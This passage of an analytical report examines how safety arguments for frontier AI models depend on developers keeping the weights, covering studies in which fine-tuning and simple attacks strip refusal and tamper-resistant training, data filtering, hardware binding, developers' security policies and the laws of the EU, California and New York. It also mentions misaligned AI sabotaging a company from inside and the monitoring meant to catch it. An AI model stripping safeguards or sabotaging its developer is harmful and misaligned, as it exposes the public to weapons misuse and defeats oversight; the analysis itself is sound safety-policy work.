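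That is good evidence for one model from 2025, and the method is worth copying for closed models. But the result may not hold for a stronger model, because a gain that left gpt-oss below the threshold could push a model that starts closer to the threshold over it. A state could also spend far more than the attacker OpenAI imagined. The argument was already unavailable for some models at the time of the gpt-oss study, because OpenAI was treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

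### Evidence about a model's goals

Some safety arguments, like Anthropic's sabotage argument for Opus 4.6, rest on evidence that the model has no harmful goals of its own. An unaltered copy has the same tendencies as the original, so this evidence still partly applies on the day of the theft, at least if the thief uses the model in similar ways.

The developer's safety test results no longer apply once the thief retrains the model. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, further training can produce new kinds of misbehaviour, sometimes even when the training data looks harmless. A thief who only wanted a better programming assistant could therefore end up with a model whose goals nobody had examined. The developer would have to repeat its tests to learn anything about the retrained model, but it doesn't have a copy.

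Good goals make a model less likely to start something harmful by itself. That is a different danger from a person asking a stripped model for help with an attack, because that person doesn't need the model to want the attack to succeed.

### Can developers make the weights harder to misuse?

Researchers have tried to build protections that stay with the weights. One approach, tamper-resistant training, hardens a finished model so that later training can't easily bring back harmful behaviour.

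Hardening has so far done badly in independent tests. All 21 models in *TamperBench* failed, including five hardened versions of a Llama model. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review of earlier work, which found that designers often reported that their defences withstood thousands or tens of thousands of training steps (small adjustments of the weights), but outside testers could undo even the best of them in several hundred. Attackers may not need to train the model at all. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that simpler methods raised the success rate of attacks on hardened models from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent.

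These defences mostly leave the dangerous knowledge in the model and try to block access to it. Keeping that knowledge out of the training data looks more promising. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data that left out documents related to biological threats. The filtering took less than one percent of the computing used for training and did not visibly harm the models' other abilities. The team then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, over 10,000 steps, and the models still did poorly on questions about it. Defences added after training had failed with less than a tenth as much further training.

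However, each run of the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost perhaps $100 to rent. OpenAI's imagined attacker had roughly ten thousand times as much to spend. *Deep Ignorance* is strong evidence that filtering slows down an amateur, but it doesn't show how long filtering would delay a state.

Another weakness of filtering is that the model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. No defence in the study withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the documents could read them without a model, so the model adds little. That seems right for a small model that looks up an answer, but less so for a frontier model that can explain the documents to a beginner and troubleshoot an experiment. Hadley similarly argues that terrorists may gain more from continued coaching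 than from any single fact.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models to be bad at the unwanted subject throughout their initial training, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. For their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to undo the protection, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering grew with model size, from about 3 times to about 20 times.

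But 2 million tokens is still tiny, about a hundredth of one percent of the model's initial training data. The figure for filtering alone is also thousands of times lower than the amount that filtered models withstood in *Deep Ignorance*, but the studies used different measures. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions. In *DETER*, too, the suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one on medical questions after a much longer attack. A developer that quotes a resistance figure should say whether it measures text prediction or question answering.

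It is also unclear how much of this applies to the models people would want to steal. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most frontier developers do some basic filtering "as part of their safety pipeline". O'Brien and colleagues found that developers who mentioned such filtering did not say precisely what they removed or how well it worked. In one comparison OpenAI published, it roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model without that cut, so removing only part of the data on a subject is evidently much less effective than removing all of it.

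All these experiments concern fields that depend heavily on facts. Filtering would probably help less against cyberattacks, because a model's skill at breaking software comes largely from the programming ability that customers pay for.

### Tying the weights to hardware

Another group of proposals would make a stolen file useless to the thief. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a range of designs. At one end, the developer encrypts the weights, and only a protected area inside an approved chip can decrypt them. At the other, a manufacturer builds the weights permanently into the chip, as the company Taalas does. *LLA* (2025) proposes something in between, a chip with a built-in lock, and reports that this design resisted many kinds of attack in its designers' own experiments.

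A chip normally has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. According to *CloakLM* (2026), someone with physical access can read the unencrypted weights from a graphics chip's memory, even on chips with confidential computing, the protected mode meant to prevent this. The paper proposes scattering the weights around the memory so that a stolen copy of the memory is harder to use. Calculating directly on encrypted weights would avoid the problem, but *CryptoTensors* (2025) notes that one pass through a fully encrypted model of about 100 million parameters takes several minutes. A chatbot needs roughly one pass for every token it writes, and frontier models are far larger.

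In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a panel from industry, government and civil society ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth among the most important projects in AI security. The project is still to "design and build" the module, so developers can't yet cite it in a safety argument.

Even a perfect hardware module would protect only the copies inside it. Developers also need copies outside it that they can train, test and move between sites, and a thief who gets one unprotected copy can run it on ordinary chips. Hardware binding can therefore help prevent theft, but it does nothing to make a model safer once a usable copy has been stolen.

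### One model, two thieves

Suppose a model can give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. Anthropic defines a novice as someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The experts it consulted said that such projects take a long time, often fail and would mostly require repeated help from a model. The safeguards can therefore miss some questions, as long as they interrupt often enough that the model never guides anyone through the whole project.

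Before release, the developer tests the model and fixes the problems it can. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a large test in which 527 non-experts wrote attack plans and 67 experts judged them. In response, the developer trained the model on more examples and updated the content filter around it. A thief would have the model without the filter and could try to undo the training.

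The earlier misuse calculation used invented figures in which 100 people a year want to carry out an attack. Ten of them could complete it with the guarded model and 40 with an unguarded one.

**A criminal group steals the weights.** The group needs chips and engineers to run a model this large, and getting them may be harder than removing the refusals. It wants money, so it sells access privately. If one in ten of the would-be attackers can find and afford the service, three of the extra 30 get the help they need, and the number who could finish rises from ten to 13. If a customer or member posts the files publicly, the number rises towards 40, though many people would still need someone else to run the model for them.

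How well the safeguards are stripped also matters. The work took 40 days with an unguarded model, and the extra 30 people would spend at most 60 days on it. If clumsy stripping damages the model so badly that the work takes 70 days, all 30 give up and the number stays at ten.

Hadley calls an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards and run on private hardware close to an ideal terrorist technology, because it is cheap, simple and unobserved. A stolen frontier model would also be unobserved, but it wouldn't be cheap or simple until someone shrank it or offered it as a service. The criminal group would add to the risk mainly by doing that work for others.

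If a state steals the weights, it probably has trained biologists already, so help aimed at novices adds little. If it keeps the copy secret, none of the 100 people can use it and the number stays at ten. The developer's claim about novices could therefore remain true even though a far more capable thief has the model.

Other claims would be harder to defend. The state could retrain the model on its own data, with a much larger budget than OpenAI assumed, and use it for cyberattacks or weapons research by professionals. Any argument that the model couldn't help with such work would have to hold even after this retraining. The risk from novices would return if the state passed the model to an armed group or lost control of its own copy.

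### How much each safeguard depends on custody

| Safeguard or evidence | Dependence on custody | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers on requests and answers | Total | The thief runs the model without them |
| Identity checks and account bans | Total | The thief decides who gets access |
| Usage monitoring | Total | The developer can't see the thief's logs |
| Patches for newly found flaws | Total | The stolen copy never receives them |
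| Developer's oversight and shutdown | Total | The developer no longer controls the machines |
| Refusal training | High | It comes with the weights, but a thief can remove it cheaply |
| Tamper-resistant training | High | Testers have repeatedly defeated it |
| Evidence that the model lacks harmful goals | High after retraining, lower before | The tests describe only the model the developer trained |
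| Removal of dangerous knowledge from training data | Moderate | It resists cheap retraining, but a thief can supply documents or spend more |
| Inability shown on the ordinary model | Moderate | A thief may add training and tools that the tests left out |
| Inability shown after determined retraining | Low | It still holds if the thief can't do much better than the testers |
| Weights tied to hardware | Total for any copy outside the hardware | One plain copy runs on ordinary chips |

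## What weight security have the developers promised, and what does the law ask?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety policies, but none unconditionally promises to protect its weights from a state determined to steal them. Anthropic came closest with its 2025 policy, which required protection against states once its models became capable enough. Since February 2026 it has only recommended this, as a standard for the whole industry. The European Union, California and New York have laws that cover weight security, but none requires a particular level on RAND's scale or any similar one.

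### Anthropic's promises up to May 2025

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards, including safeguards against weight theft. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI policy research centre. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection.

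In October 2024 Anthropic clarified which attackers its ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop and listed the controls it planned to use, which it called non-binding. Staff would lose their permanent high-level access to weights. Fake weights would serve as bait for intruders, and specialists would sweep offices for listening devices. Outside testers would simulate attacks, including ones by insiders.

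ASL-3 covered criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and states that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded states that target Anthropic specifically, for example with newly invented attacks or by recruiting an employee.

On 14 May 2025, shortly before it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude more insiders. The footnote had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the amended version excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or compromised by a state. Under the broad definition in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, sophisticated insiders can include ordinary engineers.

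The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasons. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic was worried about large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards, which it thought more likely through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Few employees could steal a model, so Anthropic thought they added little to the risk. For automated research, it was worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

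The point about jailbreaks is reasonable as a claim about likelihood. The point about the number of employees is weaker, because one employee who posts the files online gives an unguarded model to everyone who downloads them. A better reason would be that employees who steal weights are unlikely to publish them, but Anthropic does not argue this in the changelog.

The exclusion also makes ASL-3 less demanding than RAND's SL3, which covers insiders, so treating the two as equivalent overstates what Anthropic has promised.

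In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised at least ASL-4 security for future models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. It described ASL-4 as protection against weight theft by state-level attackers, but had not yet written the detailed standard.

### Why Anthropic turned higher security into a recommendation

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Higher security against theft is in the second group. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for restructuring the policy:

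- Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act.
- Governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- Some of the higher requirements would be very hard for one company to meet alone.

To illustrate the last of these, Anthropic cited RAND's finding that SL5 was not yet possible. The finding is good evidence that a company can't promise to stop the most determined states, but a much weaker reason to give up a commitment to SL4, since RAND did not say that SL4 was impossible. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

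Anthropic's other argument is that if a careful developer pauses to improve its security while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one may lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic says that this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee writing for himself, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company had bound itself. thezvi replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and advises readers to treat the new version as a plan rather than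 a set of commitments.

Both descriptions can be accurate. The old policy never legally prevented Anthropic from changing its mind, but its default was to delay a sufficiently capable model until security was state-proof. A safety argument could rely on that default, whereas under version 3.0 it has to rely on the security Anthropic actually has.

### What version 3.4 recommends

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. It covers four kinds of capability.

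| Capability | Anthropic's own plan on security | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over more kinds of use | Security roughly at SL4 |
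| Sabotage by a misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems | Report on monitoring and overall risk | Internal barriers, code review and monitoring |
| Automating or dramatically accelerating research | Experimental security projects; central logs that AI systems search for security threats and suspicious insiders | Security roughly at SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

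For new weapons, Anthropic's plan therefore excludes the states that SL4 is designed to resist. Anthropic would extend its existing protections to more dangerous subjects and tell policymakers about the most worrying threats. Its classifiers might improve as a result, but neither step would make it harder for a state to steal the weights.

The recommendation on insiders goes far beyond ASL-3. Anthropic says developers should argue that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not add much to the risk of a catastrophe. The argument should cover misuse of internal tools that have fewer restrictions than the public product, and unauthorized changes to a model. By 2026, Anthropic was recommending controls on its own chief executive once AI could automate research, but the security it promised to maintain still did not cover threats from many of its engineers.

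Anthropic says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the industry recommendations. Instead, it makes promises that depend on its competitors, and the strongest two apply to models that cross the automated-research threshold:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
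- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying its own work if necessary.

Neither promise applies if several developers are close together and one of them has poor security. A company would also feel the most pressure to continue in that situation. The second promise is especially hard to trigger for weight security because developers keep most of the relevant details secret. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing in cases these promises don't cover.

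The policy also lets Anthropic proceed even when risk across the industry is high, based partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk its own models add to what other developers already cause. Anthropic would then have to publish a comparison with competitors. If marginal risk played a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust would also have to approve the Risk Report.

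### Can SL4 support an argument about top-tier states?

For automated research, Anthropic recommends a strong argument that no user or team, including teams "backed by top-tier states", would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing weights. Anthropic says this would probably require security roughly in line with SL4.

But SL4 is meant to stop only standard operations by the leading state agencies, and SL5 is the level meant to stop their top-priority ones. Stealing a model that can automate AI research seems likely to be a top priority, because a government that shared Anthropic's worry about the global balance of power would have a strong reason to use its best people and tools.

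Standard operations could also succeed if a state tried often enough. Suppose, for illustration, that SL4 security has a 90 percent chance of stopping each one. If a state makes ten independent attempts in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Real attempts aren't independent, because defenders learn from failed attacks and attackers learn about the defences. Even so, the claim that security is likely to stop a single operation is much weaker than the claim that it is likely to prevent the weights from being stolen.

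Anthropic partly resolves the tension by saying it would set the security requirement according to the strongest plausible attackers "not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". Developers and states inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. If the United States and China both joined, for example, the strongest remaining attackers might be countries whose attacks SL4 could stop.

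SL4 is a sensible estimate of the security required if an agreement binds the strongest states, but no such agreement exists yet. Without one, the strongest plausible attackers would include the agencies capable of OC5 operations, and by Anthropic's own rule the requirement should rise to SL5.

A state could follow an agreement's safety rules and still spy on foreign companies. The qualification makes sense only if the agreement would also control what the state does with a stolen model, such as by requiring it to keep the safeguards and restrict access. Such an agreement would reduce the harm from theft more than its likelihood. It would do little to support an argument that depends on keeping a lead over the state that stole the model.

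Anthropic could also try to meet its standard without stopping the theft. The standard concerns whether a state becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, so Anthropic could argue that the state already has similar models or wouldn't use the stolen one recklessly. But that argument would need evidence about the state's models or intentions, which server security can't provide.

Reaching SL4 would therefore not be enough to meet the recommendation for automated research. The developer would also need a credible agreement with the strongest states, or good reasons to think that those states would not make theft a top priority or would do little harm with the model. SL4 fits the recommendation for new weapons better. Anthropic's example there is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, which is closer to the resources of an OC4 operation, although the level required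 by the policy again depends on the strongest plausible attacker.

### The threshold that Anthropic says it has met

The recommendation for automated research became much more pressing in November 2026. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors in a filing of 10 November that it had met its policy's threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy counts the threshold as met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal pace, automation plausibly accounts for much of the change, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

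The day before, the company had said that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside assessment published five days before the filing, had already found it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the threshold, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

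Anthropic has not said what the determination means for weight security, and told investors it was still evaluating the implications. By the policy's logic, the recommendation to argue that even top-tier states could not cause a catastrophe with stolen weights is now relevant, but Anthropic never committed to following it alone.

The determination might also trigger stronger outside checks. Version 3.4 requires at least one independent reviewer to see every section of a Risk Report if the report covers a model past the threshold and important parts of the public version are redacted. The reviewer would see the material on weight security with only legally necessary redactions, and would publish an opinion on it. However, this rule applies to models Anthropic concludes have crossed the threshold, while the determination in the filing rests on models it expects. The promise to delay while in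 the lead is broader because it includes models Anthropic "will imminently develop", but it requires clear evidence that no competitor is close.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy was apparently still in force on 12 November, since Zinner found no entry on the company's policy page later than the August Risk Report. The policy's plan for this threshold includes experimental security projects. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company had completed the first of these by October and planned to run some models in isolated environments.

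### How the other developers' promises compare

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each tie their security commitments to different events, and only Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels throughout. Each row below describes a dated version of one company's policy, starting with Anthropic's for comparison.

| Developer and version | What triggers stronger security | Attackers in scope | RAND level | Escape clause |
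|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Four capability thresholds | Mainly non-state attackers in its own plan; up to top-tier states in its recommendations | Roughly SL4, as a recommendation | No unilateral commitment to the recommendations |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Defined by types of control rather than by a class of attacker | None | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
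| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Critical capability levels" in several fields | Those matching the RAND level | SL2 for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation; SL3 or SL4 for AI research | The levels are recommendations, and adoption may depend on other developers |
| Meta, February 2025 | "High" or "critical" risk | Hackers and thieves in general | None | At critical risk, protection only as far as feasible and commercially practicable |
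| xAI, August 2025 | No capability threshold for its general standard | A motivated non-state attacker | None | States are outside the stated aim |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the firmest wording. A model with High capability needs security controls that meet the framework's High standard, and for Critical capability OpenAI said it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security. That clause became important in 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. But the framework describes High security mainly through practices such as layered defences, restricted access and independent audits. An outsider can check whether OpenAI follows these practices, but that would not show which attackers they would stop.

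OpenAI also limits its escape clause. Before relaxing a requirement because of a rival, it has to confirm that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This is a marginal-risk argument, similar to the one Anthropic allows itself. It could justify weaker security if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model, but would be much less convincing if the rival's model were less capable than OpenAI's.

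Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the easiest to compare with RAND's scale. For a model that gives serious help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it recommends only SL2, which does not protect against criminal syndicates or insiders, even though a misuse argument for such a model would depend on classifiers. The framework's highest level, SL4, is for models that could fully automate AI research. This matches Anthropic's recommendation and likewise does not cover top-priority operations by states.

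There is a reasonable case for choosing lower security levels for weapons risks. A small terrorist group usually can't carry out a sophisticated cyberattack, and stronger security slows research and costs money. The case weakens if someone else might steal the weights and pass them on, because the group would then need no hacking skills of its own.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework is unusual because Meta wrote it while publishing the weights of its leading models. Its main safeguard was the decision whether to release a model. Meta said it would not release a high-risk model, and would stop developing a critical-risk one and limit access to a small group of experts. Security against theft matters most in these two cases, since nobody needs to steal a published file. Yet for critical risk, Meta promised security only as far as was commercially practicable, which leaves open how much it would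 spend to protect a model it considered too dangerous to develop further.

xAI's promise is the simplest. It aimed for security sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. That names a class of attacker more clearly than OpenAI or Meta does, but it doesn't become stricter as the models improve. A safety argument about a much more capable future model could cite only the same standard.

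SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses AI risk management, graded these policies and seven others against 65 criteria in December 2025. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. For containment, its term for measures that include preventing weight theft, SaferAI checked whether a company defined the measures precisely for each threshold. It also asked for advance proof that the measures would be sufficient, or for outside verification. These are appropriate tests of the custody assumption, because a list of controls doesn't show how well they work together.

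The overall scores assess written policies. They are not probabilities or measurements of security, so a developer with excellent security and a vague policy would score badly. They also predate Anthropic's rewrite, which changed the status of its higher security requirements. Determining whether developers keep their promises requires evidence from inside their systems.

### What the European Union requires

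The most direct legal duty is in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The law presumes that a model is in this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

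The word "adequate" leaves open whether a developer must defend against a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. Developers that sign it must set a security goal that identifies the attackers they intend to stop, including outside non-state attackers, insiders and any others they expect. The goal must take account of the model's current and expected capabilities. The final Code doesn't specify a RAND security level.

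The Code also lists measures for protecting unreleased weights. A signatory should encrypt the weights, keep track of the devices that store them, and check the backgrounds of people who can read or change them. It may instead use other measures that achieve the same aims. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, since stealing it would add little to what a thief could already get.

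The Code requires the security goal to cover insiders, which may conflict with Anthropic's ASL-3. Anthropic has signed the Code, and its controls address some insiders, including by requiring a second employee to approve access to weights. But a security goal that left out everyone in Anthropic's broad category of sophisticated insiders would be hard to reconcile with the Code. Anthropic would need to either set a broader goal for its European obligations or explain convincingly which insiders remain covered.

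OpenAI and Google have also signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here, and Meta refused to sign. Companies don't have to sign the Code, but Article 55 is binding, so if Meta offers a model the article covers, it must show in some other way that its protection is adequate.

The Commission's AI Office checks compliance and can demand documents and evaluate models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In principle, the AI Office could reject a security goal that ignored a plausible state attacker, but the law does not explicitly require every provider to stop such an attacker.

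### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. A large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

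The developer must follow the framework it publishes. If it makes a false promise or breaks one, the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer chooses the level of security and may revise the framework if it publishes its reasons. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to describe modest measures the company is sure it can maintain, rather than an ambitious goal such as SL4.

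Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends SL4, but that policy may not be the document that counts as its legal framework. Anthropic says it addresses requirements of this kind through public documentation that includes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so California can't necessarily enforce the SL4 recommendation as a promise.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, but weight theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A government could copy a leading model's weights and use them quietly for years without triggering this duty, even though the theft itself is what matters for a safety argument. SB 53 also does not require an outside audit that might find such a theft.

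New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, then agreed with the legislature on amendments that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. Large developers will have to publish and follow a framework that includes their cybersecurity practices for unreleased weights, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the act lets each developer decide which attackers its security should stop.

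## How secure do outside assessors think the developers are?

No published audit appears to place a frontier AI developer on RAND's scale. The public evidence consists of two personal estimates, some reports that rely mainly on published documents, and a long argument on an internet forum about whether Anthropic met its own standard. The two estimates put most leading developers at about SL2 or SL3, and no assessor puts any of them at SL5. The later estimate dates from May 2025, and neither estimate gives a level for a specific company.

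### Estimates from people who know the developers

Jeffrey Ladish runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how people could misuse AI. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he gave an "informed guess" that most developers were between SL2 and SL3. He thought they could stop most opportunistic attackers, but not every well-resourced criminal group or even a moderately resourced attack by a state.

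Ladish had worked on security at Anthropic but left in 2022, when the team had two part-time people. He said that it had since grown to a few dozen and that his comments about the company reflected an outsider's understanding. He had also talked with RAND's researchers, though he was working from a ten-page interim version of their report.

Thiergart gave the other estimate on 30 May 2025. She thought most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, though a few might have started on parts of SL4 and some were much lower. She said nobody had stated this publicly. As co-leader of the SL5 task force, which includes staff from the developers, she probably had better information than Ladish, but she didn't describe that information.

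She also said in her talk that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops. RAND's benchmark for SL2 rules that out, so a developer where this still happened had not fully met SL2. Her estimate may therefore be too high for some developers.

The two estimates are nearly identical despite being made fifteen months apart. The developers may have made little progress in that time, or the two people making the estimates may guess differently. Neither estimate helps much with a particular safety argument, which concerns one developer and often one model. A developer that has started on SL4 can't necessarily stop SL4 attackers. Because the levels are cumulative, a company with hardware limits on outgoing data but no insider-threat programme would still fall short of SL3.

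The claim that nobody has reached SL5 has firmer support. The Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that hosts the task force, writes on an undated page called *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at frontier developers falls short of that level. It adds that, on the present path, developers seem unlikely to reach it before AI can automate AI research. The task force has more than 50 participants, including security engineers from the developers, so someone would probably have objected if one of the companies had already reached SL5. Thiergart helps run the task force, so its view is not independent of hers, but it agrees with RAND's 2024 finding.

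Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report also states that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, can stop the attackers that ASL-3 does not cover. If that is right, every frontier developer was below SL4 at the time. Anthropic knows its own defences and had little reason to understate them. It presumably knows much less about its rivals' defences, and saying that everyone has the same weakness makes its own look less serious.

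### Reports and ratings that rely on public documents

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious than either Ladish or Thiergart. It describes security levels as varying across the industry and says they may be "insufficient against sophisticated attackers", but it doesn't assign a level to any developer. It bases this on published research and companies' promises. Some developers have committed to protecting weights from crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment. Whether a company has made such a commitment is weak evidence of how secure it is, partly because a company can protect its weights well without announcing it.

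More favourably, RAND's 2026 report on research secrets describes the measures at its lower security levels as closely matching industry best practice that most frontier developers "might already be implementing". This fits the estimates of SL2, but the remark is tentative and does not come from an inspection.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the broadest comparison of AI companies, but it doesn't assess how well they protect their weights. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence covering 37 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, says it can't assess what companies spend on protecting their weights because they rarely disclose it. It looks instead at how they assess the cyber risks that their models create.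 Anthropic's C+ is therefore not evidence that its weights are safe.

The institute also has to assume that official company reports are truthful. It surveys the companies about whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models and general safety practices, and five of the nine responded this time. A future edition could ask which RAND level each company claims to have reached, who checked, and when. Some companies would decline to answer, but even a claim without evidence would give critics something specific to test.

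*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) contains SaferAI's December 2025 grades for companies' written policies. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would score only 54 percent, three times the median. SaferAI also criticizes vague commitments because they make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them.

Other commentators judge developers' security by their publicly known mistakes. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on Substack, concludes from three months of "cybersecurity blunders" at Anthropic that the company has a low baseline of security. Repeated simple mistakes are some evidence of poor security, because thieves exploit simple mistakes too. But a lapse in one system may be weak evidence about the servers that hold the weights, and this method makes a company that discloses its errors look worse than one that hides them.

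### Did Anthropic meet its own security standard?

The most detailed public discussion of any developer's weight security began with a forum post in November 2025. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* on the day that Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host its models. (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy.) His argument runs as follows:

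1. Under ASL-3, Anthropic had committed to being highly protected against a list of attackers that included corporate espionage teams.
2. Customers can use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft in many regions, so copies of the weights must be in many of those companies' ordinary data centres.
3. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, an espionage team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines, for example by altering access logs or redirecting a new copy to a different machine.
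4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.
5. Anthropic was therefore not protected against some of the attackers on its list.

Habryka didn't think Anthropic was being especially reckless, and said he was unsure whether good security at Anthropic was good for the world. He objected to a written commitment that didn't match what the company was doing. In a postscript he added, with much less confidence, that Microsoft's data centres were weaker than the others and might be vulnerable to a wider range of thieves.

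Two Anthropic employees replied. Jason Clinton, the deputy head of security, wrote that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions, but that he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added by email that the amendment of 14 May 2025, which removed sophisticated insiders from the standard, dealt with the concern. Holden Karnofsky also said at first that the amendment put this attack out of scope.

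The dispute then turned on who counts as an insider. The policy defined sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights". Habryka thought that "insider" plainly meant Anthropic's own staff. Karnofsky thought it could naturally include people at partner companies, but he explained that he had been thinking of those with authorised access to the weights themselves. He didn't know why the policy referred to systems. The three readings give different answers about the same people:

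| Who is a sophisticated insider? | Cloud staff who can reach the machines but may not handle weights | Cloud staff authorised to handle weights |
|---|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's own people (Habryka) | Anthropic must stop them | Anthropic must stop them |
| Anyone with authorised access to weights (Karnofsky) | Anthropic must stop them | Out of scope |
| Anyone with access to the systems (the policy's words, applied to partners) | Out of scope | Out of scope |

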